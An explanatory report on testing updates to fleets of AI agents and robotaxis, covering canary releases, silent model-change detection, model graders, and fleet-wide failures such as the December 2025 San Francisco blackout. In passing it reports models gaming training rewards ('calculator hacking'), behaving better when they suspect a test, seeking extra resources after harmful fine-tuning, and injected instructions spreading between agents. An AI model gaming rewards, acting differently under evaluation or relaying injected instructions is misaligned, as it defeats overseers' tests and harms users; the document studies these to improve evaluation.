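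Some flips happen by chance, because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) therefore runs each test case three to five times and, for safety rules, counts the case as passed only if every run passes. An agent that follows a rule 90% of the time would pass all five runs only 59% of the time. But an agent that breaks a rule once in 100 attempts would pass all five 95% of the time, so this method will usually miss rare violations.

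The same method turns every failure in live use into a permanent test case. People may update or retire obsolete cases after review, but may never drop a failing case so that a release can go ahead. Over time, this builds a good defence against repeating old mistakes, but it does little to catch new ones. For example, a company that has never had a sycophantic model may have no test for sycophancy.

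Small test sets can also miss a real decline. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated a common rule that approves a new version if its pass rate is no more than three percentage points below the old version's. With 20 to 200 test items, the rule approved 29% to 42% of the versions that were truly worse. A method that estimated the probability of a real decline and sent doubtful cases to a person still approved 22% to 35% of those worse versions.

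### Detecting a silent change of model

Fixed tasks are also useful between releases, because the provider may change the model without telling the operator. Running hundreds of tasks every hour would be expensive, but researchers have found much cheaper ways to detect that *something* has changed.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked whether models had changed by sending them the single letter "x" and asking for one token, which is a word or part of a word. Some services also return the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers averaged them over several requests and tested whether the averages had changed more than chance would explain. The method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of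 the time, compared with $146 or $332 for two alternatives.

The researchers checked 189 *endpoints*, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 7 of the 10 providers, or nearly one per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change, but one said it made changes regularly.

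Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, devised a method that needs only the text of the reply. It works as follows:

1. Set the model's randomness, or *temperature*, as low as possible. For most inputs the first token of the reply is now the same every time.
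2. Try many random inputs, three times each, and keep those that produce different first tokens. The model is almost evenly balanced between two or more tokens on these "border inputs".
3. Record how often each token appears.
4. Send the same inputs later. Even a tiny change in the model upsets the balance, so one token starts to appear much more often, or a new one replaces it.

In tests on 131 endpoints, this method was about 30 times cheaper than other text-only methods. For most services, it needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find suitable inputs.

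Neither method shows whether the model has become better or worse, or whether the provider changed the model or only the hardware. An operator can use the cheap check to decide when to run the full set of tasks, but it can miss a fault that affects only some requests. In the worst hour of Anthropic's routing error, 84% of Sonnet 4 requests were unaffected, so most single probes would have looked normal.

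### Testing for a change in behaviour

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked how to tell whether a model has become more inclined to misbehave. His method first compares two sets of answers from the same model. Any difference between them is noise, and a later change is meaningful only if it exceeds that noise. He then retrained two small open models on medical advice, varying the subtly harmful share from none to all, to see how large a change had to be for the test to detect it.

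The test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Harmful training made the models more willing to seek extra resources for themselves and to comply with harmful requests. This would not have shown up in a single score across all the questions, because the change was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour.

One of the models could reason step by step before answering, and its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model's behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An operator who tests an agent at high reasoning effort and later lowers the setting to save money could therefore expose an existing fault that the tests missed. Kaplan caused the change deliberately in small models, so the effect may be weaker or absent in large commercial ones. Testing an agent at every reasoning setting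 it will use is still an easy precaution.

### Using copied traffic

In a *shadow deployment*, the new version receives copies of real requests while the old version continues to serve customers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow deployment for high-risk medical uses, with staff recording the model's outputs but not acting on them. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) places it after tests in an isolated environment and before the canary. Copied traffic includes unusual requests that people don't think to put in a test set, and the operator can collect thousands of results in a few hours.

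OpenAI has tested a similar method. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the candidate model write the next reply. They measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared these predicted rates with the real ones after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

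When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI also had deliberately difficult prompts for, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts. Real conversations also made the models less likely to suspect a test, which matters because a model may behave better when it suspects one.

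The method was less useful for behaviour that hardly changed. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same gave forecasts about as good overall. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of their large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

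Agents make this problem worse because their tools depend on the state of the outside world. Suppose the retailer's shadow agent looks up an order that the live agent has just refunded. The shadow agent sees the completed refund and correctly does nothing, so the retailer cannot learn how much it would have refunded. If the retailer gives it a simulated payment tool that always succeeds, the trial cannot show what it does when a payment times out. The customer's next message is also a reply to the live agent, so the trial misses the effects of a long conversation with the shadow agent.

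### Grading by another model

An ordinary program can't easily check whether an agent solved a problem politely and within the rules. Many operators use another language model as a grader, which can assess every task within minutes.

A grader's mistakes can hide a large change in an agent's error rate. Suppose the retailer's grader catches 80% of wrong refunds but also flags 5% of correct ones. When 1% of refunds are wrong, it flags 5.75% of all refunds. If the careless prompt raises wrong refunds to 3%, it flags 7.25%. The real error rate has tripled, but the share of refunds flagged has risen by only about a quarter.

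Kaplan points out that a grader's consistent biases cancel out when it compares two versions, unless the grader can't detect any part of the change. This is most likely when the grader and the agent use the same model. If the model misreads a clause in the returns policy, the agent will pay the wrong refund and the grader will approve it, much as CrowdStrike's validator approved content because it relied on the same false assumption. A grader from another model family helps, though different families also share some errors, and a more capable grader may also help. When Anthropic later reviewed the code change that had caused the deleted reasoning, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

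The grader can also change without anyone noticing. *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendations, records which model did the grading on every run, along with the average scores and the share of alerts, and compares them with earlier runs. The comparison can show a shift, but not whether the grader or the product caused it. The retailer could find out by having the grader mark the same few hundred old conversations each week, all previously graded by people. Since the conversations never change, any lasting shift in the marks must come from the grader.

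### Signals from live use

Once the new version is serving customers, the operator can compare several other measures with those of the control group:

| Measure | What it can reveal | How soon | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of random samples | Faults that nobody thought to test for, including a change of tone | One or two days | Samples are small, and a reviewer may like a pleasant wrong answer |
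| Use of tools | Skipped checks, endless loops, repeated payments | Minutes to hours | A better agent may also use fewer tools |
| Refusals | An overbroad filter, or an agent that has stopped saying no | Minutes to hours | The total can stay level while the agent refuses good requests and grants bad ones |
| Undone actions, such as reversed refunds or code that programmers take out again | Mistakes that mattered to somebody | Days to months | People undo only what they notice |
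| Complaints and ratings | Faults outside every test, such as those in Claude | Hours to weeks | People rarely complain about mistakes in their favour |

Customers who receive refunds they aren't entitled to will rate the agent highly, so the careless prompt would probably raise the retailer's satisfaction score. This is the same problem as with GPT-4o. The retailer needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on the people who benefit from the mistake, such as an accountant's check of a random sample of refunds.

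Undone actions are good evidence, but the reversals often come after the bake time has ended. If disputes over refunds arrive evenly over the 60 days after a decision, only about 6% of the disputes caused by a seven-day canary's decisions will arrive before the canary ends. A coding agent's changes can likewise pass every test but prove hard to maintain months later. The operator can keep following the canary's cases after the rollout has moved on and compare them with the control group's cases from the same dates.

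### A sample promotion rule

The operator has to decide how to interpret these measures before seeing the results, because people who want to release a version can usually find a reason to excuse a bad number. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the criteria in advance, with an explicit condition for stopping the canary and a named authority to stop it. *AgentAssay* (2026), a testing method for agents, allows three outcomes: deploy the version, block it, or send it to a person if the evidence is inconclusive.

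Suppose a customer-service fleet of 100,000 agents has run a new version on 1,000 of them for three days, completing 60,000 tasks. The operator might require the following before expanding to 10,000 agents:

| Evidence | Needed to continue | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited actions, such as revealing another customer's details | None in 500 test cases run five times each, and none in live use | Stop at once |
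| Fixed tasks, with 1,000 runs of each type of request on each version | No type's pass rate falls by more than 3 points | Pause and investigate that type |
| Human review of 1,000 random cases from each version, with the version hidden | Fewer than 10 more wrong decisions than the old version | Stop |
| Model grader on every task | Share flagged no more than 0.3 points above the old version | Pause and have people check the flagged cases |
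| Refusals and payments per request | Within 5% of the old version | Pause and read 100 conversations |
| Customer ratings | Within 2 points of the old version in either direction | Pause; a rise also needs an explanation |
| Expert testers' doubts | A specific test has settled each one | Pause until it has |

If the old version gets 1% of decisions wrong, an equally good new version would fail the human review about one time in 50, and a version that gets 3% wrong would pass about one time in 20. If the grader is as accurate as the retailer's, its limit of 0.3 points corresponds to a rise in wrong decisions from 1% to 1.4%. With this many checks, a harmless version will sometimes miss a target, so most misses lead to a pause rather than an immediate stop.

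Missing data on a measure counts as failing it, and good results on one measure cannot make up for bad results on another. An engineer outside the team that built the version may stop it. The version must stay the same for all three days, which start again if the daily probe shows that the provider has changed the model. After 30 and 60 days, the operator compares the canary's reversed refunds with the control group's and reconsiders the release if the canary's are more than 20% higher.

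The retailer's careless prompt would probably raise customer ratings and reduce refusals. But reviewers would find about 30 wrong decisions in the new version's 1,000 cases, compared with about 10 in the old version's. The operator would then stop the rollout while 99% of the fleet was still on the old prompt.

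## Failures that appear only at the scale of the whole fleet

The retailer's careless prompt makes an agent get 3% of refunds wrong whether 10 agents use it or all thousand do, so a canary can measure the damage before it affects most customers. Some other changes are harmless in a few agents but very harmful in many, because the agents react to one another or share something with limited capacity, such as a road, a payment service or a team of human helpers. This kind of harm is a *whole-fleet effect*.

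### Harm as a function of fleet share

Let *q* be the share of the fleet on the new version, and *h*(*q*) the average harm per agent on that version, such as minutes of delay per day. A 1% canary measures *h*(0.01), but a full release produces *h*(1). Running the canary longer makes the estimate of *h*(0.01) more precise but gives no information about *h*(1) unless the operator already knows how *h* depends on *q*.

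Three invented cases have nearly the same harm in a 1% canary:

| How harm per agent depends on *q* | 1% of the fleet | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rises steadily: 2 + 20*q* | 2.2 | 4 | 12 | 22 |
| Stays at 2 until *q* = 0.4, then rises by 0.5 per percentage point | 2 | 2 | 7 | 32 |

If harm rises steadily, a staged rollout gives some warning. An operator who measures 2.2 at 1% of the fleet and 4 at 10% can draw a straight line through those points and correctly predict 22 for the full fleet. If harm has a threshold at 40%, the results at 1% and 10% are identical to those of a change with no whole-fleet effect, so the operator cannot distinguish the two from the early results.

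Spare capacity often produces such a threshold. If the retailer's 10 canary agents crash, the other 990 take over their conversations. If each agent can handle 20% more work than usual, customers notice nothing until more than one agent in six has crashed, and after that the queue grows quickly.

The threshold may also depend on the number of agents rather than the share. An operator can then cross it by adding agents, without changing any software.

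### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car may also request a "confirmation check", in which it waits for a remote assistant to look at the scene and confirm that the car can go.

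According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator, the company detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. it began bringing cars back because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above the usual level and the assistants fell behind. Some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up parking its cars or returning them to the depot.

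The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the basic method worked most of the time. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and the checks had worked in smaller outages. They failed this time without a bad update, because the fleet had grown much larger and a large part of it needed help on the same evening.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. This figure counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the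 stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve the car.

The city's records cover fewer events but describe their effects. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 separate reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another incident delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. These counts are probably too low because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork.

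Waymo's hotline for emergency services also had a backlog. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The hotline had already performed badly on a smaller scale in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times without getting an effective response.

Waymo has not disclosed the waiting times that matter most. It told the regulator only that remote assistants' response times were "longer than typical". At the March hearing, its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many cars there were for each remote operator. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published a few weeks before the hearing, does give a worldwide figure of about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That figure is for February 2026, and staffing may have been different in December.

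The backlog may not have been the only cause of the delays. Two days after the blackout, a Waymo spokesperson quoted in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* also blamed the blackout's effect on local connectivity. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that companies in this industry have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which can make delays keep growing. He also noticed some robotaxis blocking others. An assistant who treats each car separately might clear the one at the back of a jam while the one at the front is still waiting.

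### A queue that passes every small test

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 driverless cars is operating in a city without power. Each moving car sends the remote staff 6 requests for help an hour if it runs the new software, and none if it runs the old software. The staff can answer 2,400 requests an hour.

A 5% canary has 50 cars, which send 300 requests an hour. That is an eighth of what the staff can handle, so every car gets a prompt answer and the canary passes. The staff reach their limit when 40% of the fleet has the new software, because 400 cars send 2,400 requests an hour. The full fleet sends 6,000 an hour, so the backlog grows by 3,600 requests an hour, or one every second.

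The backlog can't grow at that rate for long if each car waits for its answer, since a waiting car sends no new requests. It levels off when 600 cars are standing at junctions and the 400 still moving send requests only as fast as the staff can answer them. Each new request then takes 600/2,400 of an hour, or 15 minutes, to reach a person. Half of those 600 cars will have stopped within about 7 minutes.

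| Share on the new software | Requests per hour if every car keeps moving | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 0 | None |
| 20% | 1,200 | 0 | None |
| 40% | 2,400 | 0 | None |
| 50% | 3,000 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| 75% | 4,500 | 350 | 9 minutes |
| 100% | 6,000 | 600 | 15 minutes |

(The table leaves out the time a person takes to answer, and the random bunching of requests, which would cause some short waits just below the limit.)

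When the power is on, the cars rarely need help. If each car requests it once every two hours, the full fleet sends only 500 requests an hour, and the operator can take the new software through every rollout stage, including 100%, without seeing any delay. With a gradual rollout, the operator catches the fault only if a blackout happens while more than 40% of the cars have the new software and the operator is still monitoring the rollout. If the city has a large blackout once every two years on average and these late stages last two weeks, the chance of a blackout during them is about 2%.

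A blackout during an early stage of the rollout could mislead the operator. If only 20% of the fleet had the new software, those cars would get through the blackout without any long waits, and the engineers would reasonably conclude that they had tested the software in a blackout. Smaller outages may have reassured Waymo in the same way. When the power fails in one district, only the cars there send requests for help, so the load on staff is similar to the load during a small canary release.

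Waymo has since changed how the system handles blackouts. An internal alert now warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dark signals so they can act sooner. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out. A Waymo director said that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at a dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

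In the invented fleet, reducing the requests from 6 an hour to 2 would cut the total to 2,000, which the staff can answer. Solving the problem by hiring alone would require two and a half times as many people. But marking a region also creates a new way for one message to change the behaviour of many cars. If somebody marks the wrong region, all the cars there will stop asking for help at the same time.

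### When the canary slows down its own control group

Comparing a canary with a control group works only if the canary does not affect the control group's results. Statisticians call such an effect *interference*.

Suppose cars on the old software also request help in a blackout, but only twice an hour each. A whole fleet on the old software sends 2,000 requests an hour, and none has to wait. Cars on the new software still send 6 requests an hour each, and all requests go into the same queue. The staff reach their limit when only 10% of the cars have been updated. At 20%, the wait settles at about 2.8 minutes per request.

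Cars with the old software also wait those 2.8 minutes. An operator who compares the average wait in the two groups therefore finds no difference, and might blame the blackout for the delay, even though it would not occur if no car had the new software.

The share of time cars spend standing still is a better measure. Updated cars join the queue more often, so they stand still about 22% of the time, compared with 9% for the others. That gap of 13 percentage points is a clear warning, but it is much smaller than the effect of a full release, in which cars would stand still 60% of the time, compared with none if the whole fleet ran the old software.

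Let *h*(*q*) and *g*(*q*) be the harm per agent on the new and old versions, respectively, when a share *q* of the fleet has the new one. The operator wants to know *h*(1) − *g*(0), the difference between an entirely new fleet and an entirely old one. The canary comparison gives *h*(*q*) − *g*(*q*). These differences are equal when agents don't affect one another, but can differ greatly when they do.

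The operator in this example would learn more by measuring how much of the shared resource each car uses. Even a single updated car in a blackout would show the rise from two requests an hour to six. The operator could then multiply the new rate by the size of the fleet and compare the result with the number of requests the staff can answer. This works only if somebody knows beforehand that staff time is the resource that will run out.

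Interference can also make a useless change look good. Suppose the retailer's agents pass difficult cases to human clerks, and customers wait 20 minutes on average. A new prompt makes agents mark every case as urgent. When 10% of agents use it, their customers go to the front of the queue and wait 2 minutes, while everyone else waits 22. The prompt appears to save 20 minutes per customer. After a full release, every case is marked urgent and the clerks work no faster, so the average wait returns to 20 minutes.

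### Robotaxis stopped in Wuhan and the Presidio

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China, some of them on elevated roads. AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu puts the number at 100 or more. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, puts it at 80 to 100 and adds that other vehicles rear-ended some of the taxis. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), the police reported no injuries and their preliminary finding was a system fault.

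Help was slow here too. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road and got no effective help from the emergency button or the phone on the back-seat screen. Another saw a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After waiting ten, the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an operator, who blamed a network fault and told the passenger to get out.

凤凰网科技 attributes the event to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a safety rule to stop on the spot. It names no source, and Baidu had not published a cause as of early September. If the explanation is right, engineers could have found part of the problem by cutting one car's connection on a test track and seeing where it stopped. A draft national standard, finished in June, would require cars to handle a lost connection safely by themselves.

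Testing the update on a single car could not have shown how long it would take to rescue the whole fleet. If ten crews each need half an hour per car, they can clear a canary group of five cars in 30 minutes, but 100 cars take them five hours. Cars still waiting to be cleared also block roads that the crews need.

*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China resumed authorisations for robotaxis in July after suspending them for several months. In August, passengers in some of Wuhan's outer districts could call Apollo Go cars again. Roads there are simpler, which lowers the risk of an accident, but a small fleet's record on quiet roads is poor evidence of how a large fleet will behave on busy ones.

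San Francisco had another, less severe episode. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in a large park, the Presidio, after the Fourth of July fireworks. Some ran out of power and needed towing. No signal had failed, and organisers announce fireworks well in advance. Human drivers were stuck as well, so it is hard to say how much of the jam the robotaxis caused. But several cars with flat batteries on the same few exit roads can prolong the jam that is draining the others, whereas one would be a minor nuisance. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked California for statewide standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

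### Overloads that outlast their cause

Some overloads continue after their original cause has gone. Computer scientists call this a *metastable failure*. The system can run normally for months at a given load, but a short disturbance can push it into a state where it stays overloaded at that same load. A common reason is that clients keep retrying failed requests.

Suppose a fleet of agents sends 700 payments a second to a service that can process 1,000. When a payment times out, the old version of the agent gives up and reports the problem, while the new version retries up to three times. Retrying works better in a canary, because most failed payments go through on the second attempt.

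Now the payment service freezes for a minute. What happens next depends on the version:

1. With the old version, 42,000 requests pile up during the freeze. When the service restarts, it works through them in order at 1,000 a second while 700 new ones arrive, so it clears the pile in 140 seconds.
2. With the new version, the service also restarts and begins with the oldest requests. The agents that sent them have already given up waiting and sent new ones, so the service's answers are useless.
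3. Since no attempt succeeds in time, each payment now leads to four attempts. The agents send 2,800 requests a second, nearly three times what the service can process.
4. The pile keeps growing, so the next answers are late as well. The service is in perfect working order, and almost no payment succeeds.

(A real payment service also needs a way to recognise repeated requests, or some customers will pay several times.)

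If a share *q* of the fleet runs the new version, the agents send up to 700 + 2,100*q* requests a second when every attempt fails. That is 721 with a 1% canary and 910 with a 10% canary, both below 1,000, so the service would recover from a freeze during either stage. If more than about 14% of the fleet has the new version, the service can stay stuck. As with the blackout, the operator learns this only if the service happens to freeze while the share is that high.

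Repairing the original fault does not end such a failure. Operators also have to reduce the number of attempts until the service can catch up, for example by switching off retries. Google's engineers did something similar in June 2025, when they limited the restarts that were overloading a shared database.

The San Francisco blackout had some of the same features. Stopped cars blocked other cars, which then needed help too. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, but this is weak evidence that the jam was sustaining itself, because part of the city was still dark and Waymo was letting passengers finish their trips.

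### Many agents making the same choice

A choice that is sensible for one agent can cause problems when a thousand agents make it. The retailer might tell its agents to offer a same-day replacement by courier to anyone whose kettle arrives broken. Ten canary agents arrange 10 deliveries a day, and their customers are happy. But if the courier company can make only 300 deliveries a day, the full fleet of a thousand agents will promise 700 more than the company can make.

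In a market, harm often rises steadily as more agents act, rather than starting at a fixed limit. Suppose 10,000 trading agents each hold the same number of shares, and a new version sells them whenever a certain kind of news appears. Each agent's sale lowers the price by 0.001% of its starting value. If a canary of 100 agents sells, the price falls by 0.1% and the average agent loses 0.05%. If all 10,000 sell, the price falls by 10% and the average agent loses 5%. The loss per agent is 100 times the canary's, and the total loss is 10,000 times the canary's.

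An accurate canary test could detect the 0.05% fall, but it would have to distinguish it from the market's ordinary movements, which are usually much bigger. During the test, the updated agents also sell to buyers who behave normally, some of whom may be agents on the old version. After a full release, those agents would be selling too. The example therefore probably understates the fall, because it assumes that the last sale lowers the price no more than the first.

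### A shared shock that does not average out

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) ask how much a large fleet protects its operator. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, but they apply their analysis well beyond banking. One example is a fleet of software agents that change, merge and deploy code, all using the same underlying AI model and tools. An update to that model could worsen every agent's judgement at once.

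They write the harm from agent *k* in one period as

*L*ₖ = *a*ₖ*MB* + *ξ*ₖ

*B* is 1 if the shared shock occurs, which has probability *p*, and 0 otherwise. *M* is the size of the shock, and *a*ₖ is how strongly it affects agent *k*, with an average of 1 across the fleet. The last term, *ξ*ₖ, is harm from the agent's own mistakes. The *ξ*ₖ are independent of one another and of the shock, and they average *μ*.

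Nagaraj and Lee measure risk by *expected shortfall*, here the average harm in the worst 5% of periods. As the fleet grows, this approaches

*Mp*/0.05 + *μ*

as long as *p* is no more than 5%. With *M* = 1, *p* = 3% and *μ* = 0.15, it is 0.75, compared with an average harm of 0.18 over all periods. Their simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the shock, the same fleet's worst 5% of periods would average only about 0.157, so adding agents removes nearly all of the ordinary variation and none of the shock.

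Nagaraj and Lee state that their parameters are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them. If *p* were 0.3% instead of 3%, the worst periods would average 0.21, not much above the overall average of 0.153. Nobody has enough records of bad model updates to say which value is closer to the truth. The main result also follows almost directly from the assumption that a single shock reaches every agent. The model is useful for estimating the damage from such a shock, but it is not evidence of how often one happens.

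The equation also assumes that the shock harms an agent equally however many others it hits, so *h*(*q*) is constant. A bad update of this kind does as much damage per agent in a canary as in a full release, so a canary can detect it if the damage appears in time. A small trial can therefore reveal a fault even if that fault would make the whole fleet fail together. For example, the CrowdStrike update that crashed machines all over the world would also have crashed the machines in a trial of ten.

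Nagaraj and Lee do recommend a canary for the code fleet, because it limits the share of agents that the shock can reach. They work out the benefit for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a production database. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of such an action in a normal period and a 50% chance when the shared shock hits it. If a share *g* of the fleet is exposed to the shock, the average harm in the worst 5% of periods is

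0.01 + 0.49 × *g* × *p*/0.05

With *p* = 3%, this is 0.304 when the whole fleet is exposed and about 0.013 when only 1% is.

However, the model treats *g* as fixed, and in a rollout it rises to 1 unless someone stops the release. The benefit therefore depends on how many bad updates the canary catches. If it catches 90% of them, the figure is about 0.042. If the faults appear only after full release, the canary catches none of them and the figure returns to 0.304. Nagaraj and Lee argue that later review and rollback can't lower it either, so the operator again has to rely on limiting which agents, if any, have permission to delete the database.

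### Agents that react to one another

Harm per agent does depend on *q* once agents respond to one another. They may read one another's messages, use one another's output or work on the same files. They may also interact when nobody expects it. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 had communicated with one another.

Nagaraj and Lee add this to their model by letting each agent's harm rise by *λ* times the average harm of the others, where *λ* is between 0 and 1. This multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1/(1 − *λ*), which is 2 when *λ* is 0.5 and 10 when *λ* is 0.9.

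The same equation can describe a partial rollout. Suppose each agent that reviews code raises one false alarm a day. A new version also takes account of other agents' alarms, and raises 0.8 of an alarm for each one that the average agent in the fleet raises. If only a share *q* of agents has this version, each of them raises

*h*(*q*) = 1 + 0.8/(1 − 0.8*q*)

false alarms a day. That is 1.81 in a 1% canary, 1.87 at 10% of the fleet, 2.33 at half and 5 after a full release. An operator who drew a straight line through the results at 1% and 10% would predict 2.5 for the full fleet, half the real figure. In the early stages, the new agents are reacting mostly to old ones, which don't react back.

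Nagaraj and Lee show that using a different model in each agent does not necessarily solve this. In one version of their model, the agents share no model, prompt or tool, but respond more strongly to one another in bad times, with *λ* rising from 0.1 to 0.6. The worst 5% of periods average 0.292, compared with 0.173 overall. They call the rise in *λ* a conjecture. In the herding experiments they cite, language models followed the crowd less than human professionals did, though instructions could change that.

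Agents can also pass a problem along. Suppose an attacker tricks one agent into following a harmful instruction, and it forwards the instruction to others. The *branching ratio*, *β*, is the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects. Below 1, the problem dies out after reaching a few agents. Above 1, it can spread through a large fleet until it has reached a share *S* that satisfies

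*S* = 1 − e^(−*βS*)

For *β* = 2, *S* is about 80%. The formula assumes that agents contact each other at random and that each contact is equally likely to pass the problem on. In a real fleet, a few agents may have far more contacts than the rest.

Different routes of transmission add up. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, each affected agent reaches an average of 0.8 others through shared credentials and tools, a level that an ordinary security audit would pass as safe. Each also persuades an average of 0.4 others through messages. The total is 1.2, so an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet.

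A new version might be more helpful to other agents and so more willing to follow their instructions. If *β* is 2 when every agent has this version, and agents on the old version ignore such instructions, the ratio during a rollout is 2*q*. In a 1% canary it is 0.02, so an affected agent almost never affects another. At 10% of the fleet it is 0.2, and even a deliberate attack on the canary would fade out after one or two agents. The ratio passes 1 when half the fleet has the new version. In a rollout with tenfold steps, that happens during the last step, from 10% to 100%.

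## Testing for whole-fleet effects before full release

A canary release to 1% of the fleet shows how a new version behaves while the other units still run the old one. An operator can test how it behaves when every unit has it by updating all the units in one small area, or by updating the whole fleet for a short time. The operator can also measure harm with different shares of the fleet updated and extrapolate to 100%, stage the rare event that might cause trouble, or simulate the fleet. An ordinary canary should still come first, because it is the easiest way to find faults that show up in a single unit.

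### Updating one whole group

In a *cluster-randomised experiment*, the operator divides the fleet into groups whose members affect one another far more than they affect outsiders, then updates every unit in some randomly chosen groups. A group might be all the taxis in one city or all the agents that work for one customer. Because every unit in the chosen groups runs the new version, comparing them with the other groups captures the effects that units have on one another.

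In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) measured how inaccurate an ordinary experiment can be without this precaution. For six days in March 2019, they compared higher and lower guest fees on 2.6 million Airbnb listings. They first put listings that guests tended to view in the same search session into groups of at most 1,000. In a quarter of the groups, they randomly assigned a fee to each listing separately, as in an ordinary A/B test. In the rest, they gave every listing in a group the same fee.

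In the ordinary test, higher fees appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing, compared with 0.277 in the grouped test. Interference therefore accounted for about 20% of the ordinary estimate, plus or minus nine percentage points. The likely reason is that guests who see expensive and cheap listings side by side book the cheap ones, which they can't do once the fee has risen everywhere. The true error was probably larger, because guests also compare listings from different groups.

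Grouping makes estimates less precise. The grouped test had three times as many listings as the ordinary one, but its estimate was only about as precise. An operator with a few large groups loses much more precision. If a city has 200 driverless cars, and the outcomes of any two of them have a correlation of 0.05, those cars provide about as much evidence as 18 independent cars.

The test group also has to include a proportional share of any limited resource the agents use. Suppose a company runs 100 refund agents for each of ten shops, and all thousand pass difficult cases to one team of clerks, who can handle 500 an hour. An agent on the old version passes on one case every five hours, and an agent on the new version passes on one every hour. If the company updates all the agents at one shop, the clerks receive 280 cases an hour, which they can handle. After a full release they would receive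 1,000. To detect this problem in advance, the company has to reserve a tenth of the clerks for the test shop. Those clerks can handle 50 cases an hour but receive 100, so 400 customers are waiting by the end of an eight-hour day.

### Switching the whole fleet back and forth

When a fleet can't be divided into separate groups, the operator can run a *switchback experiment*, dividing time into blocks and tossing a coin for each block to decide which version the whole fleet runs. The two versions never run at the same time, so they can't compete with each other. A switchback would therefore correctly show that the prompt from the earlier example, which marks every case as urgent, saves customers no time.

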